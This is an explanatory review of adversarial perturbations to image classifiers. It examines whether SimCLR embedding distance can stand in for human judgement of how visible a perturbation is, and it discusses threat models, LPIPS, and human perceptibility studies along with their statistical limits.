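# Embedding distance as a stand-in for human judgement of how visible adversarial perturbations are

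## Adversarial perturbations, threat models and embedding distances

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. An attacker of these models usually also wants the change to go unnoticed by a person who looks at the altered picture. Anyone can check the model's error by running the model, but it is much harder to determine whether a person would notice the change, because nobody has a formula for that. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, which are quantities computed from the original and altered images that ought to be small when the change is invisible.

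The oldest stand-ins for human judgement add up differences between pixels. A newer method passes the original and perturbed images through a neural network trained without labels and measures the distance between the two outputs. Moayeri and Feizi (2021), in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, proposed this for a network called SimCLR, after finding that the distance correlates with how often people report a difference. It is harder to determine whether such a correlation also justifies a defender in using the distance as a limit on what an attacker may do.

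The standard example of an adversarial perturbation involves a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an image classifier called GoogLeNet and calculated, for every pixel value in the photograph, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the classifier's error. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. In symbols the perturbation is

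$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $J$ the cost that training minimises. The step $\epsilon$ was .007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon". Goodfellow and colleagues called the added pattern "imperceptibly small", and a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), calls it unnoticeable. Both descriptions rest on the writers' own eyes and not on a test with viewers.

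Their explanation of why such small perturbations can fool a network uses only linear algebra. Suppose one unit in a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. This increase is proportional to the number of values, even if the change to each one stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of average size 0.01 and a step of 0.007, the sum grows by about 10.5.

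### Threat models and pixel norms

A claim that a classifier withstands attack means little unless it specifies which changes the attacker may make. This set of permitted changes is the threat model. It usually consists of a distance $d$ and a bound $\epsilon$. Given an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker may submit any image $x'$ with $d(x, x') \le \epsilon$, and succeeds if the classifier's output for $x'$ is not $y$.

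The two most common distances are pixel norms. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of pixel differences. Then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The L2 norm is the root of the summed squares, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single difference. Take a patch of four grey pixels with values 120, 130, 125 and 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and let the attacker change them to 123, 130, 121 and 128. The differences are 3, 0, −4 and 0. The L2 norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ and the L-infinity norm is 4. (Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, which turns these into about 0.020 and 0.016.)

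If the attacker instead changes all four pixels by 4, the L-infinity norm is still 4 but the L2 norm rises to 8. Changing only one pixel, by 8, keeps the L2 norm at 8 but doubles the L-infinity norm to 8. An L-infinity bound therefore allows small changes to every pixel, because it limits only the largest change. An L2 bound limits the combined size of the changes, so it allows large changes if they are confined to a few pixels.

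Neither formula accounts for where the changed pixels are. Shuffling the differences around the image leaves both norms unchanged, even if it turns a scatter of faint specks into a smudge on somebody's face. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, note that L2 distance does not match human vision on blurring or on spatial transformations, which shift or bend parts of the picture.

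Ideally, a defender would use the perceptual threat model, the set of all perturbations that people cannot notice. Laidlaw and colleagues define it in the same form as the other threat models. They posit a true perceptual distance $d^*$, meaning how different two images look to people, and a threshold $\epsilon^*$, which may vary from image to image, below which people cannot tell them apart. No one can compute $d^*$ or run an optimiser against it, so a distance taken from a neural network is meant to stand in for it.

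### Encoders and how SimCLR trains one

An encoder is a network that maps an image to a vector, a list of numbers called the image's embedding. The SimCLR encoder that Moayeri and Feizi used reduces a photograph with 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers, a factor of about 73. The encoder therefore discards much of the information in the picture, and training determines what it discards.

A self-supervised encoder learns without labels, from a task built from the images themselves. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, in which the task is to recognise which two altered pictures came from the same original.

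1. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two altered copies, or views, of each. Each view gets a random crop, resized to full size, then a random distortion of its colours and a random blur.
2. Pass all $2N$ views through the encoder, which gives a vector $h$ for each.
3. Pass each $h$ through a small additional network, the projection head, which gives a shorter vector $z$.
4. Compute a loss from the $z$ vectors. It is low when the two views of one image have similar vectors and when views of different images have dissimilar ones.
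5. Adjust the encoder and the head together to lower the loss, and repeat with a new batch.

At the end, discard the head and keep the encoder. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, 1 when they point the same way) and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of two views of another image, with $\tau = 0.5$. The fraction is then about 0.71 and the loss about 0.34. If the similarity to the partner drops to 0.5, the loss rises to about 0.64, and the next adjustment pushes the partners back together.

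Training in effect penalises the network for registering the differences that the augmentations in step 1 introduce. Two views that differ in colour or sharpness have to end up with nearly the same $z$. Moayeri and Feizi accordingly describe SimCLR as less sensitive to colour shifts. The augmentations were chosen without consulting human viewers, to produce features useful for recognising objects, and a person can recognise a car in two colours while still seeing that the colours differ.

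The projection head weakens this effect somewhat. The loss acts on $z$, but people afterwards use $h$, the embedding one stage earlier, and Chen and colleagues found that the head removes much of the information about colour and orientation that is present in $h$. The encoder is therefore more sensitive to the augmentations used in training than the loss alone would suggest, though how much more has to be measured because it can't be inferred from the training recipe.

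Other encoders learn from other tasks. DINO (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*) trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on a different view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and the training does not explicitly push apart the outputs for different images. A masked autoencoder (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*) learns to fill in the missing pixels of an image after about 75% of its patches have been removed at random. CLIP (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021) learns to match images with their accompanying texts and was trained on 400 million such pairs.

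CLIP is kept apart because it learns from captions, which carry human descriptions of what is in the picture, so it is not self-supervised in the strict sense. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), which compares CLIP with SimCLR, likewise treats the captions as added supervision. The strictly self-supervised encoders also differ in how they handle colour. DINO's augmentations include colour jitter and blur, much like SimCLR's, whereas the default masked autoencoder of He and colleagues uses only random cropping, so nothing in its training rewards treating a recoloured image as the same image.

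### Distances between embeddings

Write $\phi(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$. The embedding distance between an original and its perturbed version is usually one of two quantities:

$$d_{\mathrm{Euc}}(x,x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2, \qquad d_{\cos}(x,x') = 1 - \frac{\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|_2\,\|\phi(x')\|_2}.$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and cosine distance depends only on the angle between them. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a Euclidean distance of 5 but a cosine distance of 0, because one is twice the other. If all vectors have length 1, both distances rank pairs of vectors in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance. SimCLR embeddings are not normalized to length 1, so the choice of distance can matter. Moayeri and Feizi use Euclidean distance between the $h$ vectors, while SimCLR's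 loss uses cosine similarity between the $z$ vectors. Training therefore does not directly optimize the distance they propose as a measure of visibility.

The main rival among network-based distances is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It uses the intermediate results of a network, its activations, as well as what comes out near the end. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions with a vector of numbers, the channels, at every position. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the calculation first rescales the channel vector at each position to length 1. It then divides layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the width and height of the grid, so that large layers do not swamp small ones. Finally it flattens everything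 into one long vector and takes the Euclidean distance:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,x') = \|\phi_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x) - \phi_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}(x')\|_2.$$

Here $\hat g_l(x)$ stands for the rescaled activations of layer $l$. The original paper instead defines LPIPS as a sum of squared differences with an optional weight on each channel, and it fits those weights to human judgements. *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration* (2025) states that this sum equals the squared Euclidean distance between flattened, scaled vectors. With all weights set to 1, the two versions therefore rank image pairs in the same order, but their values differ, so a bound of 0.5 in the version above is a bound of 0.25 in the original.

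LPIPS compares two images position by position and includes early layers, which respond to edges and textures, whereas the SimCLR embedding is a single summary of the whole picture. LPIPS therefore keeps more detail, but its vector is much longer. Moayeri and Feizi put it at upwards of 500,000 numbers even for AlexNet, a small network by current standards, against 2,048 for SimCLR. They present the shorter vector as the key advantage of their distance, and it clearly helps for their purpose, which is training a detector of attacks from a handful of examples. It is not obviously an advantage in a measure of visibility, because a viewer might have seen any of the details it discards.

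### Two readings of the question

To compare any of these distances with human judgement, researchers also need to measure visibility. They usually use perceptibility, the share of viewers who report that the original and perturbed images differ. They then summarise the match with a correlation coefficient. Pearson correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank, so it measures only whether the two quantities rise together. If four perturbations have distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 and viewers notice them 10%, 20%, 30% and 90% of the time, the rank correlation is 1, while Pearson's $r$ is about 0.90.

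Calling embedding distance a good proxy for perceptibility can mean that it ranks a given set of perturbations roughly as people do. Its correlation with human judgements tests this directly. Moayeri and Feizi used images from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths, and none of those attacks limited SimCLR distance.

The claim can also mean that bounding the distance keeps an attacker's perturbations invisible, so that people fail to see the change in any $x'$ with $d(x,x') \le \epsilon$. This covers every image inside the bound, including those that no existing attack has produced. An attacker also searches the permitted region rather than sampling from it at random. In the LPIPS attacks of Laidlaw and colleagues, an optimiser looks for the image that most favours a wrong label. Moayeri and Feizi suggest that SimCLR distance could be useful in training classifiers against unforeseen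 attacks, but leave this to future work. Such training would need the claim to be true in something like this second sense.

A toy example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and people notice a change in proportion to its Euclidean length. The encoder outputs $a$ and drops $b$. If every attack in the study shifts $a$ and $b by equal amounts, the embedding distance is proportional to what people see, and the correlation is 1. But this correlation holds only for the attacks in the study, because an attacker who knows the encoder can change $b$ alone by any amount and keep the embedding distance at zero.

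Real encoders are not that crude, and only experiments can show whether they have directions like $b$ and whether attackers can find them. A bound can also fail by excluding changes that nobody can see. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this concern in 2014 about the then popular practice of treating Euclidean distance between network features as perceptual distance. They argued that the resemblance between the two distances is clearly flawed if two images that look the same to a person can be classified completely differently.

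## What perceptibility is and how it is measured in people

Testing whether embedding distance tracks human judgement requires collecting judgements from people. Those judgements depend on what the experimenter asks, how long viewers look, and what other images they see in the same session.

### Perceptual distance and its threshold

In the perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues, people cannot tell $x'$ from $x$ if the perceptual distance $d^*(x,x')$ is at most $\epsilon^*(x)$, a threshold that may differ between images. Faint noise that is visible in a clear sky can be invisible in gravel. If a defender sets one bound for every photograph and makes it tight enough to exclude visible noise in the sky, it will also exclude many invisible changes to the gravel. Loosening the bound to include those changes would also allow visible noise in the sky.

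People also have no sharp cutoff for noticing a change, although the inequality suggests one. The same viewer may spot a faint change on one showing and miss it on the next. As a change grows, the share of viewers who report it rises gradually, and researchers choose a point along that rise as the threshold. Psychologists call such a point a just noticeable difference.

Experiments measure perceptibility instead of $d^*$. Perceptibility is an average over many images and viewers, so it doesn't show whether some images are safer for an attacker to alter than others. A perceptibility of 39% could mean that 39% of viewers notice the alteration in each image. It could also mean that everyone notices it in 39% of the images and no one notices it in the rest, in which case an attacker who can choose the photograph has many safe options.

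### Four questions about an altered image

Researchers studying "imperceptible" attacks have asked people at least four different questions. The difference question is whether a viewer who sees both the original and the altered image can tell that they differ. The suspicion question is whether an image seen alone looks tampered with. The similarity question is which of two altered images looks more like a reference. The class question is whether the object has turned into something else.

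An image can pass one of these and fail another. If someone edits a photograph of a red car to make the car blue, reflections included, the result looks like an ordinary photograph on its own, but anyone who compares it with the original sees the difference at once. Most people would probably say that a copy of the original with faint grain added is closer to it than the blue version is, but the grainy copy is the one that looks tampered with.

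Judging which of two copies is closer to the original is also different from judging whether either copy differs from it. If one copy of a photograph is badly blurred and another badly pixelated, everyone can see both changes, and people may still agree on which copy is closer. If both changes are invisible, viewers still have to pick one, so their answers should split about evenly. An even split can therefore mean that both copies look perfect or that both look equally bad.

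Handwritten digits provide hard cases for judgements about class. A 7 with grey specks around it differs visibly from the original but is still a 7. Erasing the top stroke of a 7 may leave an ordinary 1, which nobody would suspect even though its class has changed. Viewers may also disagree if they are shown a 3 and asked which of two images is more similar to it, a copy that two short strokes have closed into an 8 or a 3 in someone else's handwriting. Those who compare shapes will pick the 8, while those who read the digits will pick the other 3.

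In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, said whether each altered sample was a digit and, if so, which one. The vast majority of samples stayed recognisable, but participants did not say whether the digits looked altered, so the result does not show how visible the changes were. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) is even further from measuring visibility. Its five annotators judged whether two images showed the "same item" and were told to answer yes even if accessories had appeared or vanished, so two clearly different images can pass the test.

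The right question depends on what the attacker needs. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on attackers' knowledge, lists five situations from earlier work: perturbations must be indistinguishable, perturbations must preserve content, inputs must not arouse suspicion, inputs must carry certain content, or inputs are unconstrained. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for a real product or system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, but found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being harder to spot, for instance because the attack keeps working for longer, but they can usually use a more visible change or a different starting image instead.

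Most viewers outside a laboratory never see the original, so asking people whether they can see a difference between $x$ and $x'$ sets a stricter standard than most attacks have to meet. If people can't tell the two apart when they see both, $x'$ alone should look no more suspicious than $x$ does. Some published detection rates are lower when viewers can compare the two images, although one would expect them to be higher.

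### Same-different and forced-choice tasks

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* used two tasks that later studies borrowed. In the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), people saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds per judgement. This task measures similarity, and people do not fully agree. If a share $p$ of viewers prefers one version, two viewers picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 68% when viewers split four to one. Average agreement across the paper's six test sets was 73.9%, so no distance should be expected to match individual answers much more often than that.

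Viewers in a 2AFC task can also decide for themselves what "closer" means. In the paper's example, a red circle could reasonably be judged more like a red square or more like a blue circle. To guard against this, the experimenters also ran a same-different task, in which every answer is either right or wrong. Viewers saw a reference patch for one second and, after a 250-millisecond gap, a second patch for one second, then said whether the two were the same.

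Distances that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of .928 across methods, so either task can help choose between distances. Only the same-different task can locate a threshold, because people in a forced-choice task cannot answer that both options look just like the reference.

### The study by Laidlaw and colleagues

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same-different task to measure how visible seven kinds of attack are. They took photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and used each attack to alter them to fool a classifier they had trained to resist that attack. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the two images of a pair in random order, each for one second, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds in between. They then answered "same" or "different". The study gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. It also included pairs of identical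 images, and workers called 4.1% of these "different".

The attacks work as follows:

- L-infinity attacks move each pixel value by at most 2, 4 or 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.
- L2 attacks have a bound of 600, 1,200 or 2,400. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 1.5, 3.1 or 6.2 per value.
- JPEG attacks alter the frequency components into which JPEG compression breaks an image.
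- StAdv shifts pixels by small amounts and so bends the picture slightly.
- ReColorAdv changes the colours of the image by a rule that maps old colours to new ones.
- PPGD and LPA are two ways of searching for adversarial images within a bound on LPIPS distance.

Each attack had a small, a medium and a large bound. The percentages are the shares of "different" answers.

| Attack | Bounds | Small | Medium | Large |
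|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2, 4, 8 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 600, 1,200, 2,400 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Perceptibility does not grow in proportion to the bound. Doubling the L-infinity bound from 2 to 4 raises the rate at which workers reported a difference by four percentage points, and doubling it again raises the rate by 28. Rates at the medium bounds range from 9% to 42%, a wide spread given that Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label as similarly perceptible. Workers noticed ReColorAdv at its medium bound slightly more often than L-infinity attacks at their large bound. PPGD and LPA use the same LPIPS bounds, but at a bound of 0.5 workers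 reported a difference three times as often for LPA.

### Sampling error and false alarms

Seven attacks at three bounds make 21 conditions. Dividing the totals gives about 133 pairs and 670 answers per condition, or five answers per pair. (Laidlaw and colleagues also mention about 1,000 annotations per condition, but this would require 21,000 answers in all.)

If the answers were independent, a share $p$ based on $n$ answers would have a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is about one percentage point for the 7% in the L-infinity row, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 9%. The interval for the 39% is 35% to 43%.

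The answers aren't independent, though, because several people judged the same pair. If the pair shows noise on a clear sky, for example, all of them are likely to answer "different". If everyone who saw a given pair agreed, each condition would contain only 133 independent observations, and the two intervals would widen to about 3–11% and 31–47%. The real uncertainty lies between this worst case and full independence.

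False alarms are a bigger problem for the small bounds. Suppose workers truly notice a share $d$ of the altered pairs, and answer "different" to 4.1% of the rest, as they did with identical images. Then

$$p = d + 0.041\,(1-d), \qquad d = \frac{p - 0.041}{0.959}.$$

The correction lowers a reported 7% to 3.0% and the 6% for JPEG attacks to 2.0%, so more than half of the "different" answers in those two cells would be false alarms. Five of the seven attacks score between 6% and 8% at the small bound, so the study's data can hardly be used to rank these five or to tell "rarely noticed" from "never noticed". The correction matters much less at the large bounds, where 39% falls only to about 36%. Any correlation with these 21 values therefore depends mostly on the medium and large bounds.

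The false-alarm rate also varies between studies. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, each viewer judged 40 control pairs, 32 identical and 8 with heavy noise. Viewers answered "same" for 70.4% of the controls, or about 28 of the 40. Even if all 28 were identical pairs, viewers still called four of the 32 identical pairs "different", a false-alarm rate of at least 12%. That is three times the rate that Laidlaw and colleagues found with nearly the same procedure. The mix of images may explain some of the gap, because people who have just seen many obvious changes may be more likely to report another. Viewers in the earlier study called 72% of the distorted pairs "different", compared with an average of 25% across the 21 conditions in the later study.

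Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well people see from how ready they are to answer "different". In its simplest form every pair gives the viewer an impression of difference that varies at random along a normal curve, and the viewer answers "different" when the impression passes a cutoff. Altered pairs give stronger impressions on average, by an amount

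$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve. With 39% hits and 4.1% false alarms, $d'$ is $-0.28 + 1.74 = 1.46$. Now let the same viewers relax their cutoff until they raise false alarms 12% of the time. They see exactly as well as before, but their hit rate rises to 61%. The model is a simplification for a task with two images in sequence, but it gives an idea of how far a perceptibility figure can move without any change in the pictures or in anybody's eyesight.

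One remedy is to make half the pairs identical and correct for bias. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) did this with 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who had up to ten seconds to say whether two images were completely identical. The perturbations targeted neurons in a visual area of the brain rather than a classifier. At a perturbation size of 1, the workers were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much stronger evidence of imperceptibility than the 7% figure alone.

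### Single images, and rates that run the wrong way

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked the suspicion question of 330 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The images were 224 by 224 pixel photographs of birds, with L-infinity perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. Participants first saw a clean image next to one perturbed at 8/255, then a clean image next to one perturbed at 1/255, to warn them that some changes are hard to see. Each participant then judged 50 images, one at a time, as perturbed or not.

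The participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. A majority of answers were correct from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% were correct at 8/255. Laidlaw and colleagues report L-infinity figures of 11% and 39% at the same two bounds, from people who could compare the perturbed image with the original.

The two sets of figures do not contradict each other, because the procedures differ in several ways that all favour detection in the survey. Participants had learned from the examples what L-infinity noise looks like, whereas the workers in the earlier study had to watch for bent lines and shifted colours too. The survey description mentions no time limit. Four of every five images were perturbed, which rewards people for answering "perturbed", although a general lean towards that answer would have raised the rate at 1/255 as well. The 50 images showed ten birds, each in one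 clean and four perturbed versions, so participants saw each bird five times and could compare the versions from memory.

Another test of single images found a much lower detection rate. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take both images and text, showed people 25 clean and 25 perturbed images in random order. Participants flagged 27.4% of the perturbed images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. The attack itself may explain part of the gap, since two attacks with the same bound can produce noise of very different texture. *SCOOTER* (2025) found from over 30,000 ratings that people easily spot images made by unrestricted attacks, which have no distance bound.

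| Study | What viewers saw | Answers on offer | Correct detections at a bound of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Original and altered image, one second each | Same, different | 39% |
| Redgrave and Czajka | One image at a time, after examples | Perturbed, not perturbed | Over 80% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | One image at a time | Perturbed, clean | 27.4% |
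| Xu and colleagues | Both images side by side | First, second, same | 61% |

### Side-by-side comparison, viewing time and display

The last row comes from *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), in which 26 volunteers saw pairs of face photographs side by side and were asked which one was perturbed. Viewers of such a pair can look back and forth to compare details. In the same-different task used by Laidlaw and colleagues, they have to remember the first image across a blank screen. When one image replaces another directly, the altered parts flicker, which draws the eye. With a blank in between, the whole screen changes at once, and people can miss even large alterations, an effect called change blindness. The same-different task should therefore give lower detection rates than a side-by-side test of the same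 images.

Measured perceptibility also depends on which answers viewers can choose. At 4/255, volunteers in the study by Xu and colleagues were right 35% of the time, which the paper equates with chance because there were three possible answers. But every pair contained a perturbed image, so "same" was never correct. A viewer who saw no difference and always answered "same" would score 0%, and one who guessed between the two images would average 50%, so the 35% may well include real detections.

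*IAP* (2025) studied adversarial patches, which alter only one small region of an image. It showed side-by-side pairs of images to 28 people with a machine-learning background, who chose one of four answers for each pair: left is adversarial, right is adversarial, both look clean, or both look adversarial. They picked out the new patches in 4.2% of cases, against 94.5% for a comparison method. The detection rate can fall towards zero because people who see nothing can choose "both look clean", whereas they would score about 50% if they had to choose left or right.

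In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten participants saw 40 perturbed images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 most perturbed. The attacks' selection rates ran from about 30% to 84%. Because participants had to select half the images, these rates would average 50% however visible the perturbations were, so they rank the attacks without measuring how visible any of them is.

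Longer viewing gives people time to search an image, while very short viewing can change what they think it shows. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each to cut off further processing. The viewers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The altered images could make them misidentify the object, so it is hard to treat what a person sees at leisure as settling which class an image belongs to.

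That experiment also controlled the viewing conditions. Viewers sat 61 centimetres from the screen in a dim room, and the image spanned 14.2 degrees of their field of view. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) likewise used one 27-inch monitor for all 18 viewers. They compared each altered image with its original side by side and graded it from "very annoying" to "imperceptible", with a separate grade for changes that were perceptible but not annoying. Online studies give up this control to recruit more participants, who use their own screens at whatever distance and brightness they like.

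The loss of control affects some attacks more than others. On a 27-inch monitor with 1,920 pixels across, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats about 17 times per degree of vision at a distance of 60 centimetres, and about 34 times at 120 centimetres. People are most sensitive to faint contrast at a few repeats per degree, and their sensitivity falls steeply for finer patterns. Leaning back can therefore hide pixel-level noise, but it doesn't make a change in a car's colour any less visible. Screen and viewing distance can change how people rank L-infinity noise against ReColorAdv, as well as the rates for each. An embedding distance computed from the image files doesn't account for the screen or the viewing distance.

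## The correlation between SimCLR distance and perceptibility

Moayeri and Feizi used image pairs and viewers' answers that Laidlaw and colleagues had collected (Feizi is an author of both papers), rather than testing viewers themselves. They ran the images through a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, with unchanged weights from an earlier SimCLR training run on ImageNet. They measured the distance for each pair as the Euclidean (L2) distance between the two images' 2,048-number embeddings.

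They then averaged these distances within each of the study's 21 conditions (seven attacks at three bounds) and plotted the averages against the share of viewers who answered "different". Pearson's r across the 21 points was 0.854. The recolouring attack, ReColorAdv, fits the trend poorly. At its large bound, viewers noticed the change more often than expected from the SimCLR distance, which Moayeri and Feizi attribute to the colour distortions in SimCLR's training. Without the three recolouring conditions, r rises to 0.892.

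Moayeri and Feizi write that participants saw the two images side by side for two seconds, but in the study they saw one after the other. The error does not affect r, because the participants' answers are the same whichever description is right. It matters to anyone reading a safe bound off the plot, because a bound that keeps detection at 10% in this study might not do so when the images are shown side by side.

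The second finding is that the seven attacks have much more similar distance distributions under SimCLR distance than under pixel L2. Under pixel L2, some attacks that bend or recolour a picture move it much further from the original than noise attacks do.

A one-pixel shift shows a problem with using pixel L2 to measure visibility. If neighbouring values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph typically differ by 20 levels out of 255, shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel gives an L2 norm of about $20 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 7{,}760$. Few people would notice the shift, but its norm is more than three times the largest L2 bound in the study. A defender who raised the bound to 7,760 to cover such shifts would also allow noise of 20 levels at every pixel, which is two and a half times the strength of the L-infinity noise that 39% of viewers noticed.

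A distance that gave similar values to similarly visible attacks would avoid this problem, because one bound could cover them all. Moayeri and Feizi show in a plot that SimCLR distance is more evenly spread across attacks, but they do not quantify this. Laidlaw and colleagues had already observed the same for LPIPS, also from a plot.

### From the correlation to a threat model

From these two findings Moayeri and Feizi conclude that SimCLR distance is "a strong proxy for the perceptual threat model". Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

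1. A distance that stands in for human perception should give equally visible perturbations equal distances, whatever kind of attack produced them.
2. SimCLR distance roughly does this for the seven attacks in the study.
3. SimCLR distance is therefore a strong proxy for the set of all perturbations that people cannot notice.

Step 1 is reasonable but incomplete. It must also require that more visible perturbations get larger distances, since otherwise a distance that is always zero would qualify. The correlation is meant to show this. Step 2 is an empirical claim that the data can support or undermine. The move to step 3 is a problem because a threat model is a set of images, and the data are averages over a few samples from it.

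Write $\bar d_a$ for the mean embedding distance in condition $a$ and $\bar p_a$ for its perceptibility. A high correlation means that

$$\bar p_a \approx \alpha + \beta\, \bar d_a \quad \text{for the 21 conditions } a,$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the intercept and slope of the fitted line. A defender who uses the distance as a bound needs something else:

$$p(x,x') \le p_{\max} \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \epsilon,$$

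where $p(x,x')$ is the share of viewers who would notice that particular change and $p_{\max}$ is the largest share the defender will tolerate.

Going from one formula to the other requires an assumption the paper doesn't state, that the relation between SimCLR distance and visibility still holds when an attacker optimises against that distance. The seven attacks can't test this because none of them limited SimCLR distance. A later experiment does include an attacker who knows the encoder, but that attacker is trying to evade an attack detector within a pixel L2 bound.

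Later work on other network-based distances gives some reason to doubt the premise. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) notes that LPIPS correlated well with human opinion in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, but it attacks a range of such metrics and finds that none is robust, including LPIPS. *LipSim* (2023) attacked DreamSim, an embedding distance fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. Tiny perturbations raised the average DreamSim distance from 0 to about 0.6, a large value on its scale, although the images still looked the same. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, judged perceptual metrics unsuitable as a common yardstick for different kinds of attack because adversarial images can fool them.

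These results show that a distance can match human judgement on ordinary images but stop matching it once somebody attacks the distance. They don't refute the claim about SimCLR distance, because they concern other distances. Also, the distance in *LipSim*'s example came out too large, whereas a defender's bound becomes unsafe when distances come out too small.

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, reports mean LPIPS values of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for L-infinity bounds of 8, 16 and 32 on a 0–255 scale. It treats the lower values as evidence of less measured distortion, a more modest claim that doesn't depend on distance matching human perception, and explicitly does not call the perturbations imperceptible.

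### How precise the figure is

Even as a description of the attacks in the study, r = 0.854 is less precise than its three decimals suggest. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is Fisher's transformation, which stretches r onto a scale where its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

For r = 0.854 and n = 21, $z$ is 1.27, with a standard error of 0.236. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.94. For the 18 conditions without recolouring, r is 0.892 and the interval is about 0.73 to 0.96.

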